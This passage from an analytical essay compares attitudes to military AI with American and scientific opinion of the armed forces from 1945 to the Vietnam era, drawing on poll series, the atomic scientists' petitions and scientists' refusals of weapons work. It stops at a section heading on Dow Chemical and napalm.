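# Public and professional attitudes to military AI, compared with views of the armed forces since 1945

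## The claim about cynicism, and how opinion of the military is measured

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use or that companies and laboratories develop for them. Its uses range from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing targets and controlling weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites autonomous drones in Ukraine and the American air strikes on Iran in 2026, for which AI reportedly helped select targets.

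Civilian firms build much of the technology, and some of their staff do not want to supply it to the military. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon over the limits Anthropic wanted on military uses of its models.

Some commentators attribute such disputes to a long-standing cynicism about the military. They say Americans admired their armed forces after 1945, lost faith in them because of the Vietnam War and have stayed cynical ever since, engineers more than most.

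### The argument from Vietnam

Joyner and Bernius (2019) gave the clearest version of this account in *The Pentagon Is Flubbing Its Pitch to Silicon Valley*, published on the defence news site Defense One. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had complained that technology companies with business in China were hampering the American military. Joyner and Bernius expected appeals like his to fail because the people he was addressing did not share the feelings of an earlier generation of businessmen.

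Their example of the earlier generation is Dow Chemical, which made napalm, an incendiary, for the Vietnam War. Dow kept making it for years, despite waves of student protest and serious damage to its reputation, out of what Joyner and Bernius call patriotic duty. They say its executives had "almost certainly" served in the Second World War or Korea, which is a reasonable guess, and few people of their age questioned whether the government was right in a war. By the time Dow stopped in 1969, the country had turned against the Vietnam War. Official lies about the war's progress, and then the Watergate scandal, made Americans "much more cynical, perhaps permanently". Joyner and Bernius add that the change was uneven and almost certainly went furthest in places like Silicon Valley.

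There is little evidence for that last step. Joyner and Bernius concede that they had no direct polling of Silicon Valley, and they inferred its views from education and ideology. In a 2018 Gallup poll, 47% of Americans called themselves "extremely proud" to be American, but only 39% of college graduates and 23% of liberals did. Because technology workers tend to be liberal college graduates, Joyner and Bernius conjectured that a "minuscule percentage" of them feel a strong affinity for America. But 23% is not minuscule, and pride in being American is not an opinion of the armed forces. In Gallup's 18 years of data on this question, the figure peaked at 70% in 2003, three decades after American troops left Vietnam, so the Vietnam War is very unlikely to have caused the later decline.

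The same article offers other causes, which fit its claim about cynicism less well than it seems to suggest. Computing in California took some of its ideals from the counterculture of the 1970s, in which people such as Stewart Brand hoped that digital technology would subvert existing power structures. The industry also recruits worldwide. Immigrants helped to found more than half of the 87 American billion-dollar start-ups in one study that the article cites, and an engineer who grew up in India never had a post-war faith in the Pentagon to lose. Conscription ended in 1973, so for most younger Americans war is something that other people do. Someone can be distant from the military in this way without thinking ill of it. Three months earlier, *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral* (Olney, 2019) had rejected a moral explanation in its title.

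The argument bundles together four claims, each of which could be false while the others hold:

1. In the two decades after 1945 the American public held its armed forces in high esteem.
2. That esteem fell during the Vietnam War and stayed low.
3. It fell further among engineers than among the public.
4. People oppose military AI because they think badly of the military.

Ordinary polls can measure what the public thought of the military before and after Vietnam. Showing that engineers' views moved further requires surveys of engineers at more than one date, because a single survey that finds them less trusting than the public cannot show that their views changed. Even if both shifts happened, they might have nothing to do with why a programmer signed a petition in 2018. The claim that they do is the hardest to test, because it requires people who have answered questions about both the armed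 forces and military AI, and even a strong correlation between their answers might come from a third factor, such as political party.

### What people object to, and why

"Opposition to military AI" is too vague to test because military AI covers such different systems. Jungherr and colleagues sort these systems by whether they take a direct part in lethal force and by how much of the decision passes from a person to the machine. They wrote one example of each combination for a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries.

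| | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | Suggesting options for attack during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human intervention |

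"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. The last example on the lethal side is a fully autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The examples barely distinguish decision support from human in the loop, because a person makes the final choice in all four. A formal right of approval also gives an officer little control if there are only seconds to use it. Jungherr and colleagues count human control as meaningful only where the person understands what the system is doing, can step in, and is accountable for the outcome. An engineer might gladly work on evacuation routes but resign over the autonomous weapon, and a survey question about "killer robots" would capture only the objection to the weapon.

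People also oppose military AI for different reasons. Cynicism is the expectation that an institution acts from bad or self-serving motives whatever it says, so a cynic will not believe the Pentagon's promise to keep a person in control. Someone who distrusts a particular government may believe that promise after a change of government. Someone who distrusts AI, and thinks it will mistake a bus for a missile launcher, probably does not want it reading X-rays either, but might accept it if the error rate fell. A principled objection is the view that a use is wrong in itself, whoever controls it and however well it works, so even a retired colonel who loves the army can hold it.

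Jungherr and colleagues kept several of these apart. They measured principled objection with three statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and left out objections that depend on how well a weapon performs. They asked separately about the benefits and risks of AI in general, and about hawkishness, which is readiness to see military force as a legitimate or necessary tool of foreign policy. They did not ask how much people trust their own country's armed forces. Hawkishness is the closest measure in their questionnaire, but not a close one, since someone who supports using military force can still think the generals incompetent.

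### Four series of polls

Most of the long-running evidence on opinion of the armed forces comes from variants of a question about how much confidence people have in the military. Louis Harris's polling firm was the first to ask it, in 1966, and The Harris Poll's *Confidence in Congress Stays at Lowest Point in Almost Fifty Years* (2012) gives the results from that year on. NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, adopted Harris's original wording for its General Social Survey (GSS), an interview survey of American households. Smith and Son's *Trends in Public Attitudes about Confidence in Institutions* (2013) gives the GSS figures for the military from 1973. Gallup began asking about institutions in 1973 but, according to Carroll's *Confidence in the Military* (2005), added the military only in 1975. The Reagan Foundation (2021), which has run the newest series since 2018, asks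 about "trust and confidence" together.

| Series | Whom or what respondents rate | Answers offered | Answers counted | Result for 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, from 1966 | The people running the military (later, "in charge of running") | A great deal, only some, hardly any | A great deal | 24% |
| GSS, from 1973 | The people running the military | A great deal, only some, hardly any | A great deal | 35% |
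| Gallup, from 1975 | The military | A great deal, quite a lot, some, very little | The top two, added | 58% |
| Reagan, from 2018 | The military | A great deal, some, a little, not much at all | A great deal | – |

The 1975 results alone show why these series should not be joined into one line. Joining them is tempting because no single series runs from the 1960s to the present without a change of wording or method. But it would suggest that confidence was the same in 1966, when Harris found 61% with a great deal of confidence, as in June 2026, when Gallup (2026) found 61% with a great deal or quite a lot. It would also suggest that confidence more than doubled between 1971, when Harris found 27%, and 1975, the year Saigon fell, when Gallup found 58%. The same mistake is possible with recent figures. *Americans’ Confidence in Military Lowest Since 2018* (2025) reported that 49% had "a great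 deal" of confidence in the Reagan survey of late 2025, whereas Gallup's 61% also includes people who answered "quite a lot".

A fixed correction can't reconcile the series either. Harris and the GSS used nearly the same question and counted the same answer, yet Harris's figure for the military was 8 points above the GSS's in 1973 and 17 points below it in 1976. Over those years Harris's figures trended down, while the GSS's fluctuated and, if anything, rose. Tom W. Smith of the GSS investigated the discrepancy in *Can We Have Confidence in Confidence?* and found that Harris had used six variations on its original wording, changed the order of the institutions listed, and sometimes asked the question straight after a set of gloomy statements about the people who run the country.

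The gloomy statements seemed a likely cause, so in 1978 the GSS team tested their effect. Half the respondents heard them before the confidence question and half after it. The results for the military were 30% and 31%, almost no difference. Smith found that NORC's interviewers pressed harder for an answer, which reduced "no opinion" responses on the military by about 2 percentage points, and that differences between the two firms' samples explained almost nothing. He never found a main cause. It is therefore sensible to follow one series at a time, and to trust a rise or fall more when a second series shows it too.

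The name pollsters use for the institution matters more than any of this. In July 1975 the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble telephoned 364 adults, split them into three groups and varied the name. Smith reports that 63% had a great deal of confidence in "The Army, Navy, and Air Force", 48% in "The military" and 21% in "Military leaders". With about 120 people in each group, any of these figures could be off by about nine points, but the 42-point gap is still wider than the whole fall in Harris's series between 1966 and 1971. In 1975, the year the Vietnam War ended in defeat, Americans seem to have thought well of the services and poorly of the people in charge, who are the people Harris and the GSS ask about. Wording still makes a difference, though a smaller one. In June 2026 Gallup found 70% confident in military veterans, 9 points more than in the military as an institution.

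It is unclear whether these questions measure cynicism. In 1978 the GSS team asked some of its respondents what they had understood by "confidence". About 35% mentioned trust and 16% competence, but only 4% mentioned leaders acting for the common good, which is most clearly the opposite of what a cynic expects. Smith thought the answers close enough to the ideas behind an established academic scale of political trust and cynicism. That seems reasonable, but someone who merely thinks the generals are bad at their job will also say "hardly any". The team also asked whom people had in mind when they rated those running the military. Of those who could name someone relevant, 31% were thinking of the civilian government, and some of these specifically of the president, so their answers were partly about the government rather than the armed forces.

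Burbach (2019), in *Partisan Dimensions of Confidence in the U.S. Military, 1973–2016*, analysed GSS responses and some of Harris's surveys and found that both Democrats and Republicans have more confidence in the military when their own party holds the presidency. A fall in confidence may therefore reflect distrust of one administration and may reverse when that administration leaves office. High confidence is also hard to interpret. Burbach's earlier article, *Gaining Trust While Losing Wars* (2017), describes it as partly an easy way for civilians who will never serve to express gratitude, even when they disagree with much of what the military wants. Burbach cites surveys from 1999 and 2013 that found high confidence and outright distrust in the same people.

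All four series also start too late to test the first part of the cynicism claim. Harris asked its question in February 1966, when American ground troops had been fighting in Vietnam for almost a year. Gallup did not ask about confidence in the military during that war, so its trend cannot show whether confidence fell then. Evidence for the 1940s and 1950s has to come from other questions.

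## Public and scientific opinion of the armed forces, 1945 to 1961

In the 1930s many Americans suspected that arms makers had helped push their country into the First World War. A Senate committee under Gerald Nye began public hearings on the munitions industry in September 1934. According to Spartacus Educational's *Gerald Nye*, the committee claimed in its reports that there was a strong link between the industry's lobbying and the decision to enter the war. In 1937 Gallup found that 64% of Americans thought entering the war had been a mistake. Time magazine reported that opinion began to shift with the German Blitzkrieg. By late November 1940, 39% still thought entering the First World War had been a mistake and 42% did not, according to Gallup figures in the online library ibiblio.

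The Nye Committee's story went beyond calling a war a mistake and cast suspicion on people's motives, three decades before American ground troops went to Vietnam. That suspicion does not seem to have extended to the army and navy themselves. In December 1935, while the committee was still at work, 48% of Americans wanted a larger army budget, 54% a larger navy budget and 74% more money for the air force, according to Gallup's *Public Opinion On U.S. Neutrality & Defense*. No more than 11% wanted to cut any of the three. In 1940, 89% told Gallup that the country's first peacetime draft was "a good thing". Americans therefore supported strong armed forces well before 1945, but their faith in the leaders who take a country to war was probably new at that time.

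### The public after victory

Pollsters in 1945 asked about generals, conscription and the atomic bomb. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1945) compiles the results that the main polling organisations released between October and December of that year, which show that the generals were popular. Half the public approved of General George Patton without reservation, and only 7% disapproved of him. Gallup's institute asked who, among people who had never held public office, might make a good president. General Douglas MacArthur came first with 26% and General Dwight Eisenhower second with 24%, while the industrialist Henry Kaiser received 8%. This question favoured the generals because it excluded politicians. When NORC asked for the two or three greatest men in American history, 61% named Franklin Roosevelt, 7% Eisenhower and 5% MacArthur.

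Evidence of public opinion of the armed forces as an institution is harder to find. The closest poll question to one about cynicism came in November 1945, when Gallup asked whether compulsory military training would create a group of military men "who will try to have too much power". Even three months after victory in the Second World War, 21% thought it would, while 62% did not.

Polls on who was to blame for Pearl Harbor gave different results depending on the question. *Fortune* magazine asked people to choose between the errors of military men and those of political men in Washington, and 44% blamed the politicians while 21% blamed the military. Among people who had voted Republican in 1944, 60% blamed the politicians, compared with only 36% of Roosevelt's voters. Gallup's institute let people name whomever they liked. Of those who had heard of the official investigation, roughly three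 in ten named the army, the navy or one of their commanders, more than named Roosevelt or his government. *Fortune*'s result is therefore weak evidence of faith in the military.

Support for a year of compulsory training for every able-bodied young man was high and fairly steady, at 66% in December 1942, 75% in November 1945 and 70% the following month. Jackson also reports 60% support among parents of children aged 12 to 18, whose own sons would have to go, and 80% among veterans of the war, who knew the army at first hand. But many people backed training as a way to keep the peace, since 59% thought it would make another war less likely. That is a judgement about national defence, which someone who disliked officers could easily have shared.

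The best-known polls of the period are about the atomic bomb. Between 10 and 15 August 1945, as Japan was surrendering, 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved (Gallup, 2005). At the end of the month, 69% told Gallup that the bomb's development was a good thing. In a *Fortune* poll that autumn, which offered more options, 54% endorsed what the government had done and another 23% thought it should have quickly dropped many more bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender. Another 14% wanted the first explosion to be over an unpopulated region, and 5% wanted no atomic attack.

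The approval shown in these numbers did not extend to every use the armed forces might make of the weapon. In August 1950, when American-led forces were facing possible defeat in Korea, Gallup found Americans opposed to using the atom bomb there by 60% to 28%. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb a year earlier, which gave people a practical reason for caution, and Korea had not attacked the United States. These differences could explain the opposition without any loss of respect for the army in the meantime.

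### The low standing of officers

Soldiers and their families were more critical of the army than the polls on generals suggest. In November 1945, 40% of people with a relative in the army told NORC that the army needed to change the way it released men, although 50% thought the system fair. The War Department then slowed the return of troops from overseas, and in January 1946 thousands of soldiers demonstrated in Manila. The protests spread to other bases in the Pacific and in Europe. The Secretary of War appointed a board under General James Doolittle to study relations between officers and enlisted men. The board attributed the resentment to poor leadership by a minority of officers and to a system of privileges that kept officers socially distant from everyone else.

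Career officers' standing was not especially high in peacetime either. NORC conducted its first national study of occupational prestige in 1947, according to *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014). Respondents ranked an army captain about a third of the way down a list of 90 occupations, below doctors, scientists and lawyers, and a corporal well into the lower half. In a 1955 national survey by the firm Public Opinion Surveys, officers ranked below public-school teachers.

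By the end of the 1950s, the low prestige of military officers had become a subject for theses. Ford (1959), in *The Bureaucracy of Destruction*, wrote that Americans had for generations viewed the professional army officer with "disfavor and distrust", and could find no recorded evidence that this had changed. Frank (1958), in *The low prestige attributed to the Air Force officer career*, studied how to improve its standing among college-educated civilians. Taylor, in *Officer Prestige*, a research paper by a serving naval officer, suspected that the belief in the navy's low status was one reason capable officers left. These writers mostly took the low prestige as given, and Taylor put little weight on the polls because of their biases. Prestige is also different from trust, since a father who wanted his son to be a doctor rather than a major may still have trusted majors completely.

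The popularity of Eisenhower, a former general, is evidence against widespread public cynicism about the armed forces. He won the presidency by wide margins in 1952 and 1956, and in every year of his presidency he came first when Gallup asked which man Americans most admired. Presidents usually come first on that question, so the election victories are better evidence. The strongest evidence is a 1958 survey by the University of Michigan's election researchers, which found that 73% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right just about always or most of the time. The question did not mention the armed forces, but it would be odd for so many people to trust the government in general while expecting the worst of its largest department.

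### Scientists on the military payroll

As the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency directed by the engineer Vannevar Bush, began to close, *Time* wrote that almost every able-bodied American scientist had worked for it in some way over the five years to 1946. Stever (2002), an engineer who worked in the wartime programme, writes in his memoir *In War and Peace* that the federal research budget grew from $280 million in 1943 to $1.59 billion in 1945.

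Defence spending fell from $81.5 billion in 1945 to $13.1 billion in 1947, but the armed forces kept paying scientists. According to Time, American universities together spent about $30 million a year on research before the war. The army and navy were now prepared to spend between $135 million and $175 million, some of it in their own laboratories and much of it on basic science. The navy had signed contracts for $600,000 with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and $350,000 with the University of Chicago. The services were also paying for work on meteors and plant cells. Time described thoughtful scientists as "thoroughly alarmed" that the military would soon be choosing what universities studied. They worried about control of research, and nothing in the article suggests that they thought the armed forces were immoral.

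Most scientists accepted military funding, but it is hard to know what they thought of the military. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, complained in a Trotskyist newspaper that the great body of them seemed content with public esteem and unexpected pay rises. *Arms and the Man*, an essay in the left-wing magazine *Dissent*, was more charitable. It argued that nobody was bribing scientists to work on weapons, but that their laboratories had come to depend on defence funds and that military agencies subsidised most jobs in science, directly or indirectly. Both writers disapproved of the arrangement and neither had survey data, but their accounts show why a long list of military contracts is poor evidence of respect for the military.

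Physics Today published a small survey of 61 physics doctoral students at a few large research institutions, who answered between May and September 1954. Nearly half distrusted the procedures for security clearance and wanted to avoid involvement with them. About 30% had formed their opinions within the previous six months, while the press was heavily covering the security case against Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The magazine stated confidently that the same students would join in defence work in a national emergency.

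The young physicists' distrust of the government was narrow. They feared investigators who might ruin a career over a scientist's politics, and a physicist could avoid secret work for this reason without objecting to the weapons. Time had already reported in 1948 that an attack by the House Un-American Activities Committee on Edward Condon, director of the National Bureau of Standards, was scaring scientists away from government jobs.

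### What the atomic scientists wanted

The best measurement of scientific opinion in this period predates the bombing of Hiroshima. In July 1945 Arthur Compton, who oversaw the atomic project's laboratory in Chicago, wanted to know how its scientists thought the government should use the bomb. Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, organised a secret ballot. About 150 of some 250 scientists voted, according to Ptak (2008), a blog post on the history of the poll. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported the count to Compton:

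| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
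| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 13% of the scientists ruled out military use of the bomb, but as a group they were far more reluctant to use it than the public turned out to be. The comparison is rough, because the scientists voted during the war and *Fortune*'s respondents answered after Japan had surrendered. A "military demonstration in Japan" is also vague, and some of the 69 scientists who voted for it may have pictured an attack on a naval base or even a town. Even if all of them did, 39% of the scientists still wanted something milder than an attack on Japan, about double the 18% of the public who told *Fortune* that they would have preferred a demonstration or no bomb at all. In this case, at least, technical people and the public disagreed twenty years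 before the Vietnam War could have divided them.

Seven members of the same laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, gave the reasons for the reluctance in a memorandum of 11 June 1945. Their argument in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) was mainly strategic. They wrote that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself because British, French and Russian physicists already understood the basic science and no country could corner the world's uranium. They estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, so the first estimate was about right.

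Franck and colleagues argued that only an international agreement based on trust could prevent a nuclear arms race. A country that had secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted to abolish such weapons. They therefore proposed to demonstrate the bomb before representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might then use the bomb against it with the approval of the United Nations and of American public opinion. If international control turned out to be hopeless, they wanted to postpone even a demonstration, because it would start the arms race while the American stockpile was still small.

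Very little of this depends on a low opinion of the armed forces. Franck and colleagues came closest when they wrote that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone", which an official censor altered in ink to a blander phrase about considerations of military tactics. They wanted political leaders to decide. Their complaint was about who had the authority to judge long-range policy, not about soldiers' motives. They also misjudged public opinion. Polls had found Americans opposed to using poison gas on Japan, so the scientists doubted that an informed public would support the atomic attack. 85% did, though Americans in mid-August 1945 knew almost nothing about what had happened on the ground in Hiroshima.

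The physicist Leo Szilard, one of the seven, followed with a petition to the president that put more weight on morality. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers said they had worked on the bomb because they feared the United States might face a nuclear attack in this war, a danger they said Germany's defeat had removed. They accepted that atomic attacks might well be effective in war, but held that the United States should not use them on Japan unless it had published its terms in detail and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. They warned that the country that set the precedent of using atomic bombs might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

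Szilard's cover letter of 4 July 1945, sent with an earlier draft of the petition, compared the scientists' position to that of Germans who had failed to protest against Nazi crimes, and said the scientists would have much less excuse for silence. But the petition objected to only one use of one weapon, and the signers would have dropped their objection if Japan had turned down a clear offer. Two lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the transcript, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate against signers.

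Four physicists more senior than the petitioners disagreed with them about what duty required. Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised the government as a panel on 16 June. The Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand, but recognised an obligation to use it to help save American lives. Its members could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (quoted in Ptak). Judging by their arguments, the panel and the petitioners, who worked on the same project, differed about what the bomb would do to Japan and to the post-war world. Neither group accused the army of bad faith.

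### Scientists who refused

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, spent part of the war working on a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused, and published his refusal in the *Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947).

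Wiener argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that handing over scientific information is not necessarily innocent. A scientist who contributes to weapons research, he wrote, ends by giving unlimited powers to the people "whom he is least inclined to trust with their use", and spreading knowledge about a weapon makes it practically certain that somebody will use it. He thought guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would give American civilians no protection. Owning them, in his view, would merely encourage "the tragic insolence of the military mind". Wiener knew that the company could get the paper from the government, so he called his refusal a protest for form's sake. But he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

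This distrust of the military is stronger than anything in the Franck Report or the Szilard petition, and it came from one of the founders of modern thinking about automatic control, at a time when Americans were naming generals as possible presidents. Wiener also thought that the missile had only one practical use and that this use was wrong, so he would have withheld the paper even from a military he trusted.

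It is not known how many scientists agreed with Wiener. The *Atlantic*'s editor described his indignation as "typical of many American scientists" who had served their country during the war. Fenwick, writing a few months later, admired Wiener's letter because he thought most scientists were too comfortable to write one. The size of the military research programme supports Fenwick's view, at least of how scientists acted, though they could take navy contracts despite private misgivings.

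In Japan, scientists' representatives refused war research as a body. The Science Council of Japan was new in 1949, and Time reported that 33,000 recognised scientists had elected its members. In 1950 the council declared that its members would never take part in scientific research for the purpose of war. In the declaration, reprinted in Science Council of Japan (2018), it explained that they did not want the disaster of war to return and needed to keep faith with their own principles as scientists. The council also recalled that at its founding it had reflected severely on how the country's scientists had behaved. Kimoto's account of the council's history lists what they had to reflect on, including poison gas, biological weapons, experiments on human beings and research on atomic bombs.

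The Japanese pledge is an almost purely principled objection. It mentions no particular weapon or government and makes no exception for wars of self-defence. It could not express distrust of the country's current army, because Japan had none when the council adopted it. The scientists largely distrusted themselves. The council repeated the commitment in 1967. The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed both declarations, but by then the main argument was about academic freedom, because officials who fund military research may interfere with its direction and keep its results secret.

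West Germany's best-known protest was much narrower and concerned the government's plan to equip its new army, the Bundeswehr, with tactical nuclear weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had described these as little more than advanced artillery. Some of the country's nuclear scientists wrote privately to the authorities. On 12 April 1957 eighteen of them, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, published a declaration, available in English as the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*. They wrote that a single tactical bomb had an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb and could destroy a small town, and that a hydrogen bomb could make an area as large as the Ruhr uninhabitable. They did not deny that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, but they did not trust it to do so in the long run. They thought a small country would protect itself best by voluntarily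 giving up nuclear weapons, and said that none of them would work on making, testing or using them.

The declaration does not oppose having an army, and The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) noted at the time that the physicists had not tried to extend their protest to the whole field of nuclear warfare. They also insisted that they wanted to continue working on peaceful nuclear energy, which may have been part of their motive. *Protest of the physicists* (Lorenz, 2011) concludes that moral responsibility was only one of many motives, alongside calculations about science policy, and that the signers mostly gained in prominence and reputation. It is fair to suspect some self-interest, but mixed motives do not make their account of a tactical bomb any less accurate.

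### Eisenhower's warning

The most famous warning of the period came in the farewell address of President Eisenhower, a former general, on 17 January 1961. He said the United States had acquired a permanent arms industry alongside an immense military establishment, and he asked Americans to guard against the "unwarranted influence" of this military-industrial complex. In a less often quoted passage, he warned that government contracts were replacing intellectual curiosity in the universities, that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars, and that public policy might become the captive of a scientific and technological elite. Scientists had expressed the same worry about contracts and federal money to Time's reporters in 1946, when the contracts were new.

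Eisenhower supported the armed forces even as he warned about the military-industrial complex in his 1961 farewell address. He called the military establishment vital to keeping the peace and accepted that the country needed an arms industry, so the address is a poor marker of when mid-century trust in the armed forces began to decline. He warned against the complex's influence "whether sought or unsought". The Nye Committee had accused arms makers of lobbying their country into a war, but Eisenhower described a risk that would exist even if every general and contractor were honest.

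The phrase "mid-century respect" is about half right for the public. Americans admired the generals who had won the war, supported compulsory training and mostly trusted their government, but they gave career officers only a modest place among the professions, and many former soldiers resented the officers they had served under. We can't know how they would have answered a survey question about confidence in the military. The phrase fits scientists less well, and the later history of engineers' opinion does not start from a period of unquestioning loyalty. Many scientists worked for the military, and some of the most eminent thought it their duty, but at Chicago in 1945 most of those who voted wanted to give Japan at least a warning before the full use of the weapon they had worked on.

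## How the Vietnam War changed opinion, 1962 to 1975

The United States had thousands of military advisers in South Vietnam in 1962 and sent its first ground combat troops in 1965. More than 500,000 American troops were there by 1968, and the war eventually killed more than 58,000 American troops, according to Newport and Carroll's *Iraq Versus Vietnam*. Opinion turned against the war slowly. In March 1966, 25% of Americans told Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake, according to Gallup's table (26% according to Allen, Samaranayake and Albrittain's *Iraq and Vietnam*). A majority (53%) first said so in August 1968. By January 1973 the figure was 60%, and 29% still thought the war had not been a mistake.

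People who called the war a mistake were not necessarily cynics, or even doves. In a Gallup poll in late March 1966, 47% of Americans called themselves hawks, who wanted to step up the fighting, and 26% called themselves doves, who wanted to slow it down. That spring, a California engineer complained to Gallup that "we're playing games with our young men" and wanted a showdown that would win the war. Someone with that view could easily have called the war a mistake by 1971, believing the government had never fought it properly.

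Older Americans were also more likely than younger ones to oppose the war early on. Gallup data in *AGE based view of the war* (2017) show that in August 1965, 29% of people aged 50 and over called it a mistake, compared with 15% of those under 30. Older people were still more critical in 1973. Americans who had been adults throughout the Second World War were therefore quicker to doubt this war than those who had been children then or were born later. This fits poorly with the idea that an older, trusting generation gave way to a younger, cynical one.

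### Confidence in the military and in other institutions

Harris found in February 1966 that 61% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the people running the military (Allen and colleagues give 62%). When Harris next asked the whole adult public, in August 1971, 27% did. According to Smith, the raw data from both surveys are lost, so nobody can resolve the one-point difference or, more importantly, check whether graduates and engineers lost confidence faster than other people. It is also unclear when confidence fell in the five years between the surveys.

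Harris asked about nine other institutions in the same surveys, and confidence in all of them fell. These are the shares with a great deal of confidence in the people running each one, from the table published by The Harris Poll:

| Institution | 1966 | 1971 | Change, 1966–71 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The military | 61% | 27% | −34 | 24% |
| Major companies | 55% | 27% | −28 | 19% |
| The Supreme Court | 50% | 23% | −27 | 28% |
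| Colleges and universities | 61% | 37% | −24 | 36% |
| Congress | 42% | 19% | −23 | 13% |
| The executive branch | 41% | 23% | −18 | 13% |
| Organised religion | 41% | 27% | −14 | 32% |
| Medicine | 73% | 61% | −12 | 43% |
| The press | 29% | 18% | −11 | 26% |
| Organised labour | 22% | 14% | −8 | 14% |

Confidence in the military fell the most, by 34 points, but much of this was part of a general decline. Average confidence in the other nine institutions fell by 18 points, from 46% to 28%, which leaves 16 points specific to the military. This probably overstates the difference, because an institution that starts high has further to fall. If the military had lost the same proportion of its support as the other nine, it would have stood at 37% in 1971, 10 points above the actual figure. On these rough estimates, between a quarter and a half of the fall was specific to the military.

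Vietnam may still have contributed to the rest of the fall, since the war probably damaged confidence in Congress and the presidency too. But it is hard to see why a war would more than halve support for the Supreme Court. Americans were losing confidence in the leaders of almost every institution, and even in 1971 they had more confidence in the military than in any other institution except medicine and the universities.

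Trust in the federal government followed a different timetable. Bell (2025), in *Public Trust in Government*, gives the share of Americans who trusted it always or most of the time, which had been 73% in 1958:

| 1964 | 1966 | 1968 | 1970 | 1972 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 65% | 62% | 54% | 53% | 36% |

Trust had already dropped 12 points by December 1966, a month after Gallup found only 31% calling the war a mistake. The steepest fall, of 17 points, came between 1972 and 1974, when American troops were leaving or had left Vietnam and Watergate was bringing down President Richard Nixon. Between 1966 and 1972, changes in trust depended heavily on party. As Nixon, a Republican, replaced the Democrat Lyndon Johnson, trust fell from 71% to 48% among Democrats but rose from 54% to 62% among Republicans. A permanent loss of innocence would have lowered trust among Republicans too,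 since the country turned against the war in those same years.

Polls give conflicting evidence on whether Watergate lowered confidence in the military as well as the presidency. The National Science Board's *Public confidence in institutional leaders, by type of institution* (2020) shows that in NORC's survey, the share with a great deal of confidence in the people running the executive branch fell from 29% in 1973 to 14% in 1974, while the military's share rose from 32% to 39%. Harris's figure for the military fell over the same period, from 40% to 33%.

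Allen and colleagues compare Harris's 1966 figure with NORC's 32% from March 1973, a fall of about 30 points, but Harris's own series fell by 21 points over those years. In NORC's 1973 survey, the military was level with the Supreme Court, 9 points above Congress and only 5 points below the scientific community.

Americans' feelings about the military as a whole changed much less than their confidence in the people running it. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people to rate the military on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Specific Sources of Trust in Generals* (Margulies and Blankshain, 2022) reports that the average fell only from 75 in 1964 to 70 in 1972, while the share who thought the war was a mistake rose from 25% to 57%. In 1968, people who said they were paying attention to Vietnam were more likely than others to feel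 positive about the military (79% versus 70%).

Margulies and Blankshain suggest that the public may have blamed civilian policymakers for the war. That fits the thermometer ratings, but it does not explain why confidence in military leaders fell so far. Perhaps people distinguished generals from soldiers, as they seem to have done in Procter & Gamble's wording test in 1975. However, Allen and colleagues mention a 1971 Opinion Research Corporation survey that asked about "our Armed Services in general" and found ratings similar to those for military leaders. Still, the thermometer ratings fell only five points in eight years of an unpopular war, which is weak evidence of national cynicism.

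### Dow Chemical and napalm

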